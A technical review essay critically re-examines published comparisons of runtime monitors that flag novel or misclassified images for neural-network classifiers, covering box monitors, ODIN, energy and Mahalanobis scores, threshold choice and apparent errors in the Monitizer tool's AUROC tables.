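
That third is hard to reconcile with the near-total false alarms on fog and snow, because a finished monitor rejects the same familiar images regardless of which novel images are in the test. Perhaps the fog and snow tests used different familiar images, or counted as false alarms some foggy images that the network still classified correctly.

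### Were the monitors no better than random?

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the monitors are "no more accurate than a random monitor". This is too strong if it means that the monitors' outputs were unrelated to novelty. A random monitor rejects a fixed share of inputs regardless of their content, so its MCC averages zero, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in a test with $n$ images, or 0.03 for 1,000 images. ODIN's lowest result could easily be chance in a test of that size, but the box monitor's lowest, 0.11, is more than three standard deviations from zero. All three box results are better than chance unless the test sets had fewer than about 300 images.

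The results are still poor. The best MCC either monitor achieved on unknown classes was 0.23. In a test with equal numbers of familiar and novel images, a monitor would get that score by rejecting 61.5% of the novel images and 38.5% of the familiar ones, and few applications could tolerate that many false alarms.

The verdict may be literally true of accuracy, though, because accuracy depends heavily on what share of the images is novel. If 17% are novel, the monitor in this example is right about 61.5% of all images. A random monitor that rejects 10% of all images is right about 76%, because it accepts most of the familiar ones.

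The lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence that the monitors are equally good. It could just as well mean that each does well on some test sets and badly on others, as ODIN's results on unknown classes, which range from 0.03 to 0.23, suggest.

### Changes to the box monitor and ODIN

Both monitors differed from their original designs in ways that probably affected the results. Ferreira and colleagues projected the neuron values onto two dimensions and drew the boxes there, whereas Henzinger and colleagues check every neuron and project onto two dimensions only to draw a figure.

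A projection can hide the changes a box monitor is good at detecting, such as activity in a neuron that was inactive for a whole class. Each projected coordinate combines many neurons, so a change in one may be too small to move the point out of its box.

On the other hand, boxes in two dimensions should cause very few false alarms. With one box per class and 500 training images, the formula for independent neurons gives a rate of less than 1%. The rate would reach a third only if each box came from about ten images. So if the boxes did discard a third of the familiar signs, the more likely cause is that new images landed in different places from the training images, because of the projection, the network's overfitting or both. That would be a problem with this implementation and this network, and would be weak evidence about boxes that cover all neurons.

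For ODIN, Ferreira and colleagues set the threshold at the lowest confidence on any training image. ODIN then accepts every training image, just as a box monitor accepts every input used to build it, but the threshold depends on a single image. If confidence on new images of familiar classes were distributed as it is on the 50,000 training images, about one in 50,000 of the new images would fall below the threshold.

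Such an extreme threshold can make a good score look almost useless. If ODIN rejected 1% of novel images at this threshold, its MCC would be 0.07 in a test with equal numbers of familiar and novel images. Yet if the familiar and novel scores followed Gaussian curves with the same spread, ODIN's rejection rates for familiar and novel images would correspond to an AUROC of about 90%. Its low MCCs could therefore reflect the threshold more than the score. Liang and colleagues had also tuned ODIN's temperature and input shift on novel images, and choosing these differently would change the score.

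As a result, the two monitors probably had very different false-alarm rates. The experiment compares the monitors together with their rules for choosing thresholds, so it can't show which one would catch more novel inputs at the same false-alarm rate.

### An inconsistency in the published figures

The results for traffic signs against CIFAR-10 contain a further problem. Let $\pi$ be the share of novel images in a test, $P$ the precision and $R$ the recall, which is another name for the detection rate. The monitor rejects a share $\pi R/P$ of all images, and substituting this into the definition of MCC gives

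$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{\sqrt{R}\,(P - \pi)}{\sqrt{(1-\pi)(P - \pi R)}}.$$

This equation can be solved for $\pi$ if the MCC, precision and recall are known. The earlier example with 1,000 images had a precision of 60/105 = 0.571, a recall of 0.6 and an MCC of 0.54, and the equation gives the correct share of novel images, 10%. For a monitor with an MCC close to zero, precision alone gives a rough estimate of that share.

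For traffic signs against CIFAR-10, the published figures for the box monitor imply that about 80% of the images were novel, while those for ODIN imply about 17%. These percentages can't both be right if the monitors were tested on the same images.

The two shares add up to almost 100%, which suggests that one row may count novel images as positives while the other counts familiar ones. The sizes of the datasets fit this explanation. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images and the GTSRB test set has 12,630, so a test that used all of them would be 83% CIFAR-10 and 17% GTSRB. If the rows do differ in this way, their precision and recall aren't comparable, but their MCCs are, because MCC doesn't change when the two classes swap roles.

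If the proportions of novel images were different, the MCCs aren't comparable either. A monitor that rejects 30% of novel images and 5% of familiar ones has an MCC of 0.23 when 80% of the images are novel, and 0.32 when 17% are. That difference is as large as some of the gaps between boxes and ODIN.

Rerunning the experiment would be the most direct way to find out. The code is public, but Ecosyste.ms' *PRDC_2021_SUT_module*, a catalogue entry for the repository, lists 214 dependencies. They include a driving simulator, a file-search tool and parts of the Ubuntu operating system, so the list seems to cover everything installed on one researcher's computer. Anyone repeating the experiment would first have to work out which of them the monitors need.

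### Counting errors instead of novel inputs

In their next comparison, *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue that a monitor's goal should be to reject wrong predictions and accept correct ones, whether or not the input is novel. They call this *out-of-model-scope* detection.

Novelty detection and error detection both require rejecting images of unknown classes, but they can require different decisions on altered images, such as foggy ones. They also differ on familiar images that the network misclassifies, which a perfect novelty detector must accept and a perfect error detector must reject.

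Guérin and colleagues illustrate this by brightening CIFAR-10 test images. Their ResNet classified 93.7% of the original images correctly, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. None of these levels is an obvious boundary between familiar and novel images.

On a test set of 10,000 original images and the same 10,000 brightened by a factor of 3, a perfect novelty detector would reject every brightened image, discarding 5,520 correct predictions along with 4,480 wrong ones. It would also accept the network's 630 mistakes on the originals. Measured as a detector of the network's errors, it would have a recall of 88% and a precision of only 45%.

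Guérin and colleagues simulated such a detector on 27 test sets with two networks each. Even on unknown classes, its median recall of errors was below 93%. This result is a valid warning against treating novelty detection as a complete safety check, but the recall depends mainly on the network's accuracy and the mix of images. If a test has equal numbers of familiar and novel images and the network misclassifies a share $e$ of the familiar ones, the detector catches $1/(1+e)$ of all errors. It therefore catches 93% when the error rate is 7%, and 79% when it is 27%, as it was for the networks trained on CIFAR-100. The gap between detecting novelty and detecting errors shrinks as the network becomes more accurate.

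### Does the ranking change?

Guérin and colleagues then compared real monitors, this time including boxes. The others were the Mahalanobis score, softmax confidence, energy, and two versions of ReAct, which clips unusually high values in the last hidden layer before computing softmax confidence or energy.

The familiar datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Each had nine test sets: three with unknown classes, three with altered images (brightened, blurred or pixelated) and three with adversarial attacks. Using a DenseNet and a ResNet for each familiar dataset gave 54 scenarios. Each pair of monitors was compared across these scenarios with a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences between paired results to check whether one monitor was better.

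The ranking changed depending on whether Guérin and colleagues counted errors or novel inputs. The box monitor clearly had the highest recall for errors but not for novel inputs. The benefit of ReAct was also clearest for errors. They conclude that the best novelty detector is not necessarily the best error detector.

It doesn't follow that boxes are especially good at detecting errors. A box monitor has no threshold to adjust, and it rejects the same images however the evaluators score them. For every other monitor, Guérin and colleagues used the threshold with the best F1 score:

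$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The best threshold depends on which inputs count as positive. If it was recomputed for each way of scoring, the competing monitors' decisions changed, unlike those of the box monitors.

This alone could reverse the ranking by recall. A monitor that rejects everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of positives. If half of the inputs are novel, its F1 score is 0.67, and a weak detector may have no threshold that scores higher. In the brightness example, only 26% of the predictions are wrong, so rejecting everything gives an F1 score of 0.41 when the evaluators count errors as positives. A weak detector is then more likely to reach its best F1 score by rejecting fewer inputs, which lowers its recall. The box monitor could therefore rank first in recall without being any better at detecting errors.

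Recall also does not measure false alarms. Guérin and colleagues report averages for a simple version with one box per class, which caught 75% of errors with a precision of 68%. If half of the network's predictions were wrong, a monitor with these figures would reject 35% of the correct ones. If a quarter were wrong, it would reject 12%. These rates are not small, and a softmax threshold set to reject as many correct predictions might catch just as many errors.

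The 54 scenarios are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. They come from only three familiar datasets and six trained networks, and the nine scenarios for each network share the same familiar images. A monitor that happens to suit one network may therefore do better in all nine of that network's scenarios. The Wilcoxon test assumes the scenarios are independent, so its p-values are probably too low.

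A second experiment by Guérin and colleagues is more informative about boxes because it compares two versions of the same box monitor. One version built its boxes from all training images, and the other used only those that the network classified correctly, as Henzinger and colleagues do. Leaving out the misclassified images raised the recall of errors from 75% to 77%. Precision rounded to 68% both times, although the Wilcoxon test found a slight loss. Their CIFAR-10 ResNet had misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but so few images can matter because a box depends only on the extreme values. In a two-dimensional map of the training images, many of the misclassified ones were outliers that greatly enlarged the boxes.

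### Thresholds for unknown threats

A user who doesn't know what will go wrong can't choose an F1 threshold using examples of the novelty in the test. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, measured how much knowing the novelty in advance matters. They compared a box monitor with three boxes to the Mahalanobis score, softmax confidence and energy on the same three familiar datasets, with nine threats for each, and scored all four by errors.

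For each monitor and threat, they chose a threshold using four different collections of images:

1. familiar images only
2. familiar images and examples of the threat in the test
3. familiar images and examples of the other eight threats
4. familiar images and examples of all nine threats

The evaluation always used separate images. Familiar images alone are enough to choose a threshold because the network misclassifies some of them, and these serve as examples of errors.

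Thresholds worked best when the collection contained familiar images and the actual threat. Adding the other eight threats made them worse. With those eight already in the collection, it made no significant difference whether it also contained the actual threat, probably because the others drowned it out. For a user who can't predict the threat, familiar images alone were the best choice, provided that the threshold maximised the *g-mean*,

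$$\sqrt{R \times S},$$

where $S$ is the share of correct predictions that the monitor accepts. A monitor that rejects everything has a g-mean of zero, so this measure avoids the problem with F1. In Dang and colleagues' first attempt, F1 led to thresholds that rejected every test image in 116 of 864 experiments.

In the same study, the common rule of accepting 95% of correct predictions gave a lower F1 score and g-mean than choosing the threshold by g-mean, but a higher precision. The 95% rule can still be used to compare detectors at a fixed false-alarm rate, but the resulting threshold isn't necessarily the one a user would want.

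Dang and colleagues pooled the four monitors in their statistical tests because they wanted to rank ways of choosing thresholds. They don't say whether box monitors lost less performance than the energy or Mahalanobis detectors when the threat was unknown. That comparison would have been useful, since the original box monitor needs no novel images and its supporters could reasonably expect an advantage in that case.

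Their results still affect how to read the comparison by Guérin and colleagues. If the F1 thresholds in that comparison came from the test images, the competing monitors benefited from information that a real user would lack and that the box monitor did not use. In normal use, their F1 scores would probably be lower than in that test.

The Mahalanobis score was also at a disadvantage, because both studies applied it only to the last hidden layer and Dang and colleagues left out the input shift. In Lee and colleagues' own tests, using several layers and shifting the inputs had improved its results a great deal, although they tuned both on novel images.

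### Clustered intervals against a Mahalanobis score

In 2024, Hashemi and colleagues also scored monitors by errors, but fixed the share of correct predictions that each monitor accepts. Their new monitor clusters each class's neuron values, as a box monitor does. Each cluster then has its own Gaussian intervals and a vote among the neurons. They compared it with their 2021 monitor, which doesn't use clusters, and with a multivariate Gaussian for each class that scores inputs by Mahalanobis distance.

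Every monitor's threshold accepted 90% of correctly classified familiar images. The table shows the share of wrong predictions that each one caught on CIFAR-10.

| Wrong predictions on | 2021 intervals | Clustered intervals | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar images | 10.8% | 21.7% | 24.2% |
| Traffic signs | 19.0% | 39.0% | 57.0% |
| Textures | 4.0% | 15.0% | 12.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.0% | 20.0% | 25.0% |
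| Gaussian noise | 7.8% | 19.5% | 18.9% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 5.6% | 26.2% | 15.6% |
| Changed contrast | 20.0% | 32.4% | 42.5% |
| Blur | 5.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Inverted colours | 8.1% | 21.8% | 22.0% |
| Rotation | 6.9% | 20.7% | 20.6% |
| Changed lighting | 15.8% | 24.6% | 34.5% |

A monitor that rejected 10% of all inputs at random would catch 10% of the errors in every row. The 2021 monitor caught a smaller share in seven of the eleven rows, so it was worse than random rejection for most of these threats. Evidently, unusual images often produced neuron values closer to the middle of the training range than correctly classified familiar images did.

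Clustered intervals and Mahalanobis distance both exceed 10% in every row, though only slightly in some. Mahalanobis distance is ahead in six rows and clustered intervals in five. The largest gaps are on traffic signs, where Mahalanobis distance leads by 18 points, and on salt-and-pepper noise, where clustered intervals lead by almost 11. The figures for traffic signs, textures and CIFAR-100 are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 images in each set. If so, the 5-point difference on CIFAR-100 may well be due to chance.

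The clustered monitor is the closest to a box monitor in this experiment, but it uses Gaussian intervals instead of each neuron's minimum and maximum, and it allows some neurons to fall outside their intervals. Hashemi and colleagues didn't test plain boxes because their 2021 paper had found the Gaussian monitor to be at least as good. They made that comparison by counting novel inputs on different networks, so the ranking may not hold when evaluators count errors.

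Both the 2021 monitor and the clustered interval monitor did much better with traffic signs (GTSRB) as the familiar data than with CIFAR-10. In the GTSRB test, the clustered monitor caught 50% of the network's mistakes on familiar signs and 75% of the novel CIFAR-10 images, compared with 41% and 70% for the 2021 monitor. The GTSRB results table doesn't include Mahalanobis distance, so it can't show whether intervals outperform it on traffic signs.

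Clustering lowered the detection rate of Mahalanobis distance for every threat. On misclassified CIFAR-10 images, the rate fell from 24.2% without clusters to 20.1% with two and 16.2% with three. Clustering lets monitors that use a separate interval for each neuron account for correlations between neurons, but a single multivariate Gaussian already does this.

### Weighing errors against lost predictions

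Counting errors doesn't settle how to weigh a missed error against a lost correct prediction. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures for this. The *safety gain* is the danger the monitor removes, the *residual hazard* is the danger that remains, and the *availability cost* is the useful work the system loses because of the monitor.

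If every wrong prediction is equally dangerous and every correct one equally useful, the safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost are each a share of the inputs. In the earlier example with 1,000 images, the monitor rejected 60 of 100 novel images and 45 of 900 familiar ones. If the network misclassified 50 of the familiar images and the monitor rejected 15 of those, the safety gain is (60 + 15)/1,000 = 7.5%, the residual hazard is also 7.5%, and the availability cost is 3%. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the danger without a monitor, which is 15% here.

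The measures are more useful when some errors are worse than others. Overlooking a pedestrian on the road is more dangerous than overlooking one on the pavement, and a monitor that mostly catches harmless errors could have high recall but a small safety gain. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (2022), by the same research group, reports a similar result for drones that must choose an emergency landing site. Some monitors did well on individual measures but added little to the safety of the whole system.

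The choice between boxes and statistical detectors may also depend on which threats the system is likely to face. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by the Toulouse researchers, supports scoring by errors but recommends testing a monitor separately on every threat that a safety analysis identifies. An average over unknown classes, blur and adversarial attacks could hide a monitor's failure on the one threat that matters to a given system.

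## Comparisons in Monitizer, a tool that tunes every monitor

In most of the experiments above, researchers tuned some monitors and left others at fixed settings. Monitizer, an open-source tool from the Technical University of Munich, Masaryk University and Audi, searches for good settings for every monitor before testing it. Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024) present the tool in *Monitizer* and use it to compare a box monitor, ODIN, the energy score and the 2021 Gaussian monitor, which takes a vote across neurons on whether their values are close to the class mean. Two of the paper's six authors, Jan Křetínský and Stefanie Mohr, also helped design the Gaussian monitor, but not the other three.

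### How the tool tunes and tests

Monitizer comes with 19 monitors, nine datasets and 15 trained networks, and users can add their own. A full run works as follows.

1. The user picks a network, its familiar dataset and a monitor whose parameters are still open. For energy these are the threshold and the temperature.
2. The user also picks a tuning target, which is one kind of novelty, and a minimum share of familiar inputs that the monitor must accept. Azeem and colleagues used 70%.
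3. A search tries different parameter values on validation images and keeps the values that detect the most novel images of the chosen kind while meeting the minimum. It can draw values at random, go through a regular grid or follow a gradient.
4. The tool tests the tuned monitor on separate images of every kind of novelty and reports each detection rate separately.

Monitizer *generates* some of the novel inputs by changing the brightness or contrast of familiar images, blurring, inverting or rotating them, adding noise, or applying the FGSM attack. The rest are *collected* from other datasets. For MNIST digits, these are CIFAR-10 photographs, textures, SVHN house numbers, Fashion-MNIST clothing and KMNIST's handwritten Japanese characters.

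The collected test sets are small. In a sample run on the *Output* page of Monitizer's documentation, an energy monitor rejected 84% of the CIFAR-10 photographs and 56.84% of 10,000 digits, with a precision of 1.456%. These figures imply that there were 100 photographs, since 84/(84 + 5,684) = 1.456%. The paper's detection rates for collected images are also all whole percentages, as they would be with 100 images per set. A rate of 31% from 100 images has a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 40%. The generated sets have 10,000 images each, so their rates have much narrower intervals.

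Monitizer tunes the box monitor using novel images, which the monitor's inventors did not use. According to Monitizer's *Implemented Monitors*, the search can change only the clustering threshold and which layers the monitor watches. The adjustment that would help most is enlarging the boxes, as Henzinger and colleagues did for traffic signs. The search can't do this, so it has no fine control over the false-alarm rate.

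### Digits, with photographs as the tuning target

In the first comparison, Azeem and colleagues tuned the four monitors by random search to detect CIFAR-10 photographs with an MNIST network. The box monitor then accepted 91% of familiar digits, the energy monitor 97%, the Gaussian monitor 71% and ODIN 83%.

The next table gives each detection rate in percent, followed in brackets by that rate minus the monitor's false-alarm rate. This difference is zero for a monitor that rejects inputs at random, whatever share it rejects.

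| Test images | Box | Energy | Gaussian | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar digits (false alarms) | 9.1 | 3.3 | 28.9 | 16.8 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0 (−9.1) | 17 (+13.7) | 99 (+70.1) | 2 (−14.8) |
| Textures | 0 (−9.1) | 23 (+19.7) | 99 (+70.1) | 1 (−15.8) |
| House numbers | 2 (−7.1) | 38 (+34.7) | 93 (+64.1) | 0 (−16.8) |
| Clothing | 1 (−8.1) | 51 (+47.7) | 91 (+62.1) | 14 (−2.8) |
| Japanese characters | 1 (−8.1) | 31 (+27.7) | 91 (+62.1) | 15 (−1.8) |
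| Gaussian noise | 9.3 (+0.3) | 7.8 (+4.6) | 28.6 (−0.3) | 19.1 (+2.3) |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 8.7 (−0.3) | 6.5 (+3.3) | 37.9 (+9.1) | 18.4 (+1.6) |
| Contrast | 8.0 (−1.1) | 2.4 (−0.9) | 43.1 (+14.3) | 17.6 (+0.8) |
| Blur | 9.7 (+0.7) | 5.5 (+2.2) | 20.2 (−8.7) | 18.3 (+1.4) |
| Inverted colours | 0.0 (−9.1) | 0.0 (−3.3) | 100.0 (+71.1) | 0.1 (−16.8) |
| Brightness | 8.3 (−0.7) | 2.3 (−0.9) | 37.5 (+8.6) | 17.4 (+0.6) |
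| Rotation | 8.3 (−0.7) | 7.7 (+4.4) | 42.2 (+13.3) | 19.8 (+2.9) |
| FGSM attack | 16.0 (+7.0) | 62.9 (+59.6) | 76.0 (+47.1) | 13.1 (−3.7) |

The box monitor clearly beat random rejection only on the FGSM attack. On noise and most other alterations, it rejected altered digits about as often as ordinary ones. On collected images it did worse than chance. It accepted all 100 photographs, and a monitor that rejected 9% of inputs at random would have less than one chance in 10,000 of doing that.

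On every collected dataset, energy caught more novel images than boxes and raised fewer false alarms, so it comes out ahead without any adjustment. Both failed completely on inverted digits. An inverted digit is mostly white, so its pixel values are much higher overall than those of a normal digit on a black background. That probably raises the raw outputs, and higher raw outputs make an image count as more familiar under the energy score.

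The same explanation makes the box monitor's 0% on inverted digits puzzling, since unusually high neuron values should exceed the boxes' upper limits. The Gaussian monitor, which also checks neurons one by one, caught all of them. The search may have chosen an unsuitable layer for the boxes, or the implementation may have a fault. Azeem and colleagues don't discuss the possibility. The result is weak evidence against boxes in general, especially since Henzinger and colleagues reported many detections on MNIST with their own code.

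ODIN's results are just as odd. Here it rejected 17% of digits and none of the 100 house numbers, although Olber and colleagues had found high AUROCs for it on MNIST with larger networks.

The Gaussian monitor had the highest raw detection rate in every row, and Azeem and colleagues describe it as excelling across all kinds of novelty. It also raised by far the most false alarms. If we subtract each monitor's false-alarm rate from its detection rate, the Gaussian monitor still led in ten of the 13 rows, but the energy-based detector led on Gaussian noise, blur and FGSM. The Gaussian monitor was worse than random on blur and no better than random on Gaussian noise.

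### What the search missed

Energy is the easiest of the four monitors to tune, but the search tuned it badly. At a fixed temperature, raising the energy monitor's false-alarm rate can only increase the number of novel images it catches. The best threshold under the stated goal should therefore accept close to 70% of digits, but the search stopped at one that accepts 97%.

Monitizer's *Optimization* warns that a random search can miss the best settings if it tries too few. The default configuration in Monitizer's *Developer Manual* requires at least 70% acceptance but makes only one random draw. In the documentation's sample run, the search tried two thresholds and kept one that accepted just 43% of digits. Evidently the tool can return a monitor that misses the minimum if no setting it tried meets it.

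In a second example from Monitizer's documentation, the tool found a much worse threshold for detecting noise when it optimized for noise alone. It tuned the energy-based detector for a weighted mix of two targets, Gaussian noise and rotation. With all the weight on noise, the threshold it chose caught 0.3% of noisy digits. With a quarter of the weight on noise, the threshold caught 51.4% of them and still accepted 72.7% of familiar digits.

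That second setting also allows a rough comparison with the Gaussian monitor, which had nearly the same false-alarm rate. The energy detector caught 51% of noisy digits and 48% of rotated ones, while the Gaussian monitor caught 29% and 42%. The two runs may have used different MNIST networks, but the gap on noise is large.

For other kinds of novelty, we can estimate energy's detection rates from the AUROCs that Azeem and colleagues report, if we assume that the energies of familiar and novel images follow Gaussian curves with the same spread. At the false-alarm rate of 3.3%, energy's AUROCs of 75% on CIFAR-10, 82% on Japanese characters and 94% on FGSM give predicted detection rates of 19%, 29% and 64%. The observed rates were 17%, 31% and 63%, so the assumption works well for these three.

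On the same curves, energy detects about 65% of CIFAR-10 images, 77% of Japanese characters and 95% of FGSM inputs at the Gaussian monitor's false-alarm rate of 28.9%. The Gaussian monitor caught 99%, 91% and 76%. With better tuning, energy would therefore still trail on photographs and characters, though by less, and would be well ahead on the attack.

### Changing the tuning target

Azeem and colleagues then repeated the comparison with Japanese characters as the tuning target, with the monitors still accepting at least 70% of MNIST digits. This time they tuned energy and ODIN by grid search and the Gaussian monitor by random search. They plotted the results but gave no table.

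The ranking changed, with the box monitor detecting more noisy images than the other three and also leading on altered images, except inverted ones. The Gaussian monitor detected more clothing, Japanese characters and inverted digits than the energy detector, which did better on noise, blur and rotation. ODIN accepted more familiar digits but nearly always detected the fewest novel images.

The box monitor may have come first on noisy and altered images without distinguishing them from ordinary digits. In the first run, it rejected both at almost exactly the same rate. If that was still true after the second tuning, boxes that rejected more ordinary digits would also have rejected more noisy ones, which could explain the lead.

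Energy's advantage over the Gaussian monitor in this run is similarly weak, because energy accepted fewer familiar digits. In the documentation's example, however, energy did better on noise at nearly equal false-alarm rates.

Azeem and colleagues use the two runs to argue that rankings depend on the tuning target. They point out that the Gaussian monitor detected more Gaussian noise when tuned on photographs than when tuned on Japanese characters. But the detection rate after tuning on photographs was 28.6%, just below the false-alarm rate of 28.9%. The monitor rejected more noisy images with this tuning, but it was no better than chance at telling them apart from clean ones.

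The two runs differ in search method as well as target, because only the second used a grid search for energy and ODIN. Some of the change in ranking may therefore come from the search method. To isolate the effect of the target, Azeem and colleagues would have needed to use the same search in both runs, preferably with several random seeds.

A third comparison used CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and blurred images as the target. Energy did better than the Gaussian monitor on six kinds of novelty and worse on four, and ODIN did worse than both on all ten. The box monitor has no result because it ran out of memory on a machine with 190 GB.

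The finished boxes are far too small to have filled that much memory. The training vectors collected to build them are a more likely cause. The first layer of VGG-11, one of the library's two CIFAR-10 networks, produces 65,536 values per image. For 50,000 images, that is about 13 GB at four bytes per value, before k-means makes any copies or other layers are added. Henzinger and colleagues had built boxes for CIFAR-10 on a small network by watching only layers near the output, so the failure is probably due more to this implementation or its choice of layers than to the method.

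Tuning also takes time. A run on MNIST took between two and 37 minutes, and the slowest run on CIFAR-10 took nearly five hours.

### AUROC columns that add up to 100

Azeem and colleagues also tested the monitors at their default settings, computing AUROC on a fully connected MNIST network. They compared 19 monitors and variants on 12 kinds of novelty. They left out the box monitor because it has no single threshold, although a graded distance like that of Lukina and colleagues would have given it one.

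From the table, Azeem and colleagues conclude that there is "barely any common behavior among the monitors". The columns for energy and *max logit*, a detector that uses the highest raw output, cast doubt on this. Their AUROCs add up to 100 in 11 of the 12 rows and to 99 in the other. On CIFAR-10, for example, energy has 75 and max logit has 25.

The definitions rule out such different results if both scores point the same way. At temperature 1, with $K$ classes,

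$$f_{\max} \;\le\; \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i} \;\le\; f_{\max} + \log K.$$

The middle term is the energy with its sign changed. For an input with a softmax confidence of 99%, it differs from the max logit by 0.01. Energy and max logit should therefore rank most inputs in nearly the same order and have almost equal AUROCs.

Reversing a score turns an AUROC of 75 into 25, because it puts every correctly ordered pair of inputs in the wrong order. The sums of 100 most likely arose because the AUROC calculation reversed the scores for one of these two columns.

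The tool's documentation suggests that the energy column is correct and the max logit column is reversed. The code in the *Developer Manual* returns the middle term above, which is higher for familiar inputs. In the sample run, energy rejected 57% of familiar digits, 84% of photographs, 90% of Japanese characters and only 12% of inverted digits. It was therefore better than chance on photographs and Japanese characters and worse than chance on inverted digits, which matches the energy column.

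Seven of the 19 columns have AUROCs below 50 on all four collected datasets in the table: max logit, entropy, the Gaussian monitor, KL matching, k-nearest neighbours (KNN), SHE and ViM. Entropy measures how evenly the softmax probabilities are spread. KL matching compares those probabilities with the average for each class, KNN measures the distance to nearby training inputs, and SHE compares an input with a stored average for each class. It would be strange for seven published methods to do worse than chance on photographs, house numbers, clothing and Japanese characters, although a detector can do so on one kind of novelty.

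The direction of the scores could explain most of these columns. In the paper's general description, a monitor rejects an input when its score is *below* a threshold. That is right for energy and softmax confidence. But a long distance to the nearest neighbours or high entropy means that an input is novel, and so does a high SHE energy, according to Monitizer's list of monitors. If the AUROC calculation treated low scores as novel for every monitor, it would reverse these columns.

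Max logit must be explained differently, because a high raw output normally indicates a familiar input. But the score's sign varies between implementations. In pytorch-ood, a separate library, *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.maxlogit* negates the highest raw output. If Monitizer's version did the same, its column would also be reversed. The manual does not specify which direction a score should have, so such an inconsistency could easily go unnoticed.

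### The Gaussian monitor's 6%

The correction matters most here for the Gaussian monitor, the only one in the table from formal methods. Its published AUROC on CIFAR-10 is 6%, which the correction would change to 94%.

The tuned results provide separate evidence for this. After tuning, the Gaussian monitor caught 100% of inverted digits at a false-alarm rate of 28.9%. Allowing more false alarms can't lower the detection rate, so the area under the curve must be at least (1 − 0.289) × 1.00, or 71%, but the table lists 0%. For CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives at least 70%, but the published figure is 6%.

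The calculation assumes that both results come from the same score, but they may not. According to the manual, the Gaussian monitor has no score function because it uses a separate voting threshold for each layer. Monitizer's current source code instead computes AUROC for a variant called "gauss-one", and the tool has a module for a Gaussian monitor with one layer. If the published column also came from a one-layer variant, the lower limits wouldn't strictly apply to it. It would still be surprising if one version detected inverted digits almost perfectly while the other ranked every one of them as more familiar than the real digits.

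The table below shows some of the published AUROCs and, after the arrow, their values if the score is reversed. The Mahalanobis figures are for the plain score on a graphics processor.

| Monitor | Inverted | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Japanese characters | Gaussian noise | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 21 | 75 | 91 | 82 | 65 | 94 |
| Softmax confidence | 56 | 78 | 89 | 82 | 61 | 92 |
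| Max logit | 79 → 21 | 25 → 75 | 9 → 91 | 18 → 82 | 35 → 65 | 6 → 94 |
| Entropy | 47 → 53 | 22 → 78 | 10 → 90 | 18 → 82 | 37 → 63 | 7 → 93 |
| Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 98 | 98 | 62 | 82 |
| KNN | 0 → 100 | 2 → 98 | 9 → 91 | 10 → 90 | 48 → 52 | 27 → 73 |
| ViM | 0 → 100 | 3 → 97 | 10 → 90 | 14 → 86 | 46 → 54 | 23 → 77 |
| Gaussian monitor | 0 → 100 | 6 → 94 | 6 → 94 | 16 → 84 | 48 → 52 | 21 → 79 |

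With the reversed scores, the results follow a clearer pattern. The first four monitors use only the network's outputs and have almost the same AUROCs on everything except inverted digits. The last four use neuron values from inside the network. They separate inverted digits almost perfectly and do better than the first four on CIFAR-10, but worse on the FGSM attack. The Gaussian monitor behaves like a distance-based detector, though Mahalanobis matches or beats it in every column.

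In the published figures, the energy detector beats the Gaussian monitor on ten of the twelve kinds of novelty. With the Gaussian scores reversed, it leads on only five: both kinds of noise, blur, rotation and FGSM. The reversed scores also agree better with the tuned comparison, where the Gaussian monitor did very well on collected images and poorly on Gaussian noise and blur.

Part of the claim that monitors behave differently still holds. GradNorm, a detector based on the size of a gradient, has an AUROC of 89% on Gaussian noise and 0% on inverted digits, and reversing its score would make it succeed on the digits but fail on the noise. No monitor is best at detecting every kind of novelty, so Azeem and colleagues' advice to choose one for the kind that matters still applies.

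The reversal is still an inference from the numbers and the documentation. Reversing every column with a low AUROC would be a bad rule, because it would make a failed detector look successful. The evidence for reversal is strong for max logit, which is nearly identical to energy, and fairly strong for the Gaussian monitor because of its tuned results. For the other five, the evidence is mostly how their scores are defined.

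Even a correct AUROC doesn't ensure good performance in use. Dang and colleagues point out that a high AUROC suggests a good threshold exists, but the user still has to find it. On CIFAR-10, for example, Energy had an AUROC of 75% but detected only 17% after tuning.

### The same Mahalanobis score on two processors

Azeem and colleagues publish the AUROC table twice because some results differ greatly between a graphics processor (GPU) and an ordinary one (CPU). The table has two Mahalanobis columns. "MDS" is the plain score, and "Mahalanobis" is a *relative* variant that adjusts the distance for how far inputs are from the training data as a whole.

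| Novel images | Plain, GPU | Plain, CPU | Relative, GPU | Relative, CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese characters | 98 | 53 | 97 | 50 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 100 | 46 | 100 | 47 |
| House numbers | 98 | 55 | 98 | 54 |
| Clothing | 97 | 54 | 90 | 48 |
| Inverted digits | 100 | 12 | 100 | 12 |
| Blur | 28 | 54 | 54 | 55 |

The relative variant was almost perfect on Japanese characters when run on the GPU and no better than chance when run on the CPU. The processor made a bigger difference here than the method does in most comparisons in this field.

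According to Azeem and colleagues, neuron values computed on the two processors differ by up to 0.000001. They blame a function in the Python library scikit-learn that computes covariance matrices, and report that tiny changes in its input can change its output by a total of up to 10,000.

A covariance calculation alone is unlikely to magnify errors so much, since it only averages products of neuron values. The network's hidden layers have 100 neurons each, so the covariance matrix for one layer has 10,000 entries. If the neuron values are around 10, changing each by 0.000001 moves each entry by about 0.00002, which adds up to about 0.2 across the whole matrix.

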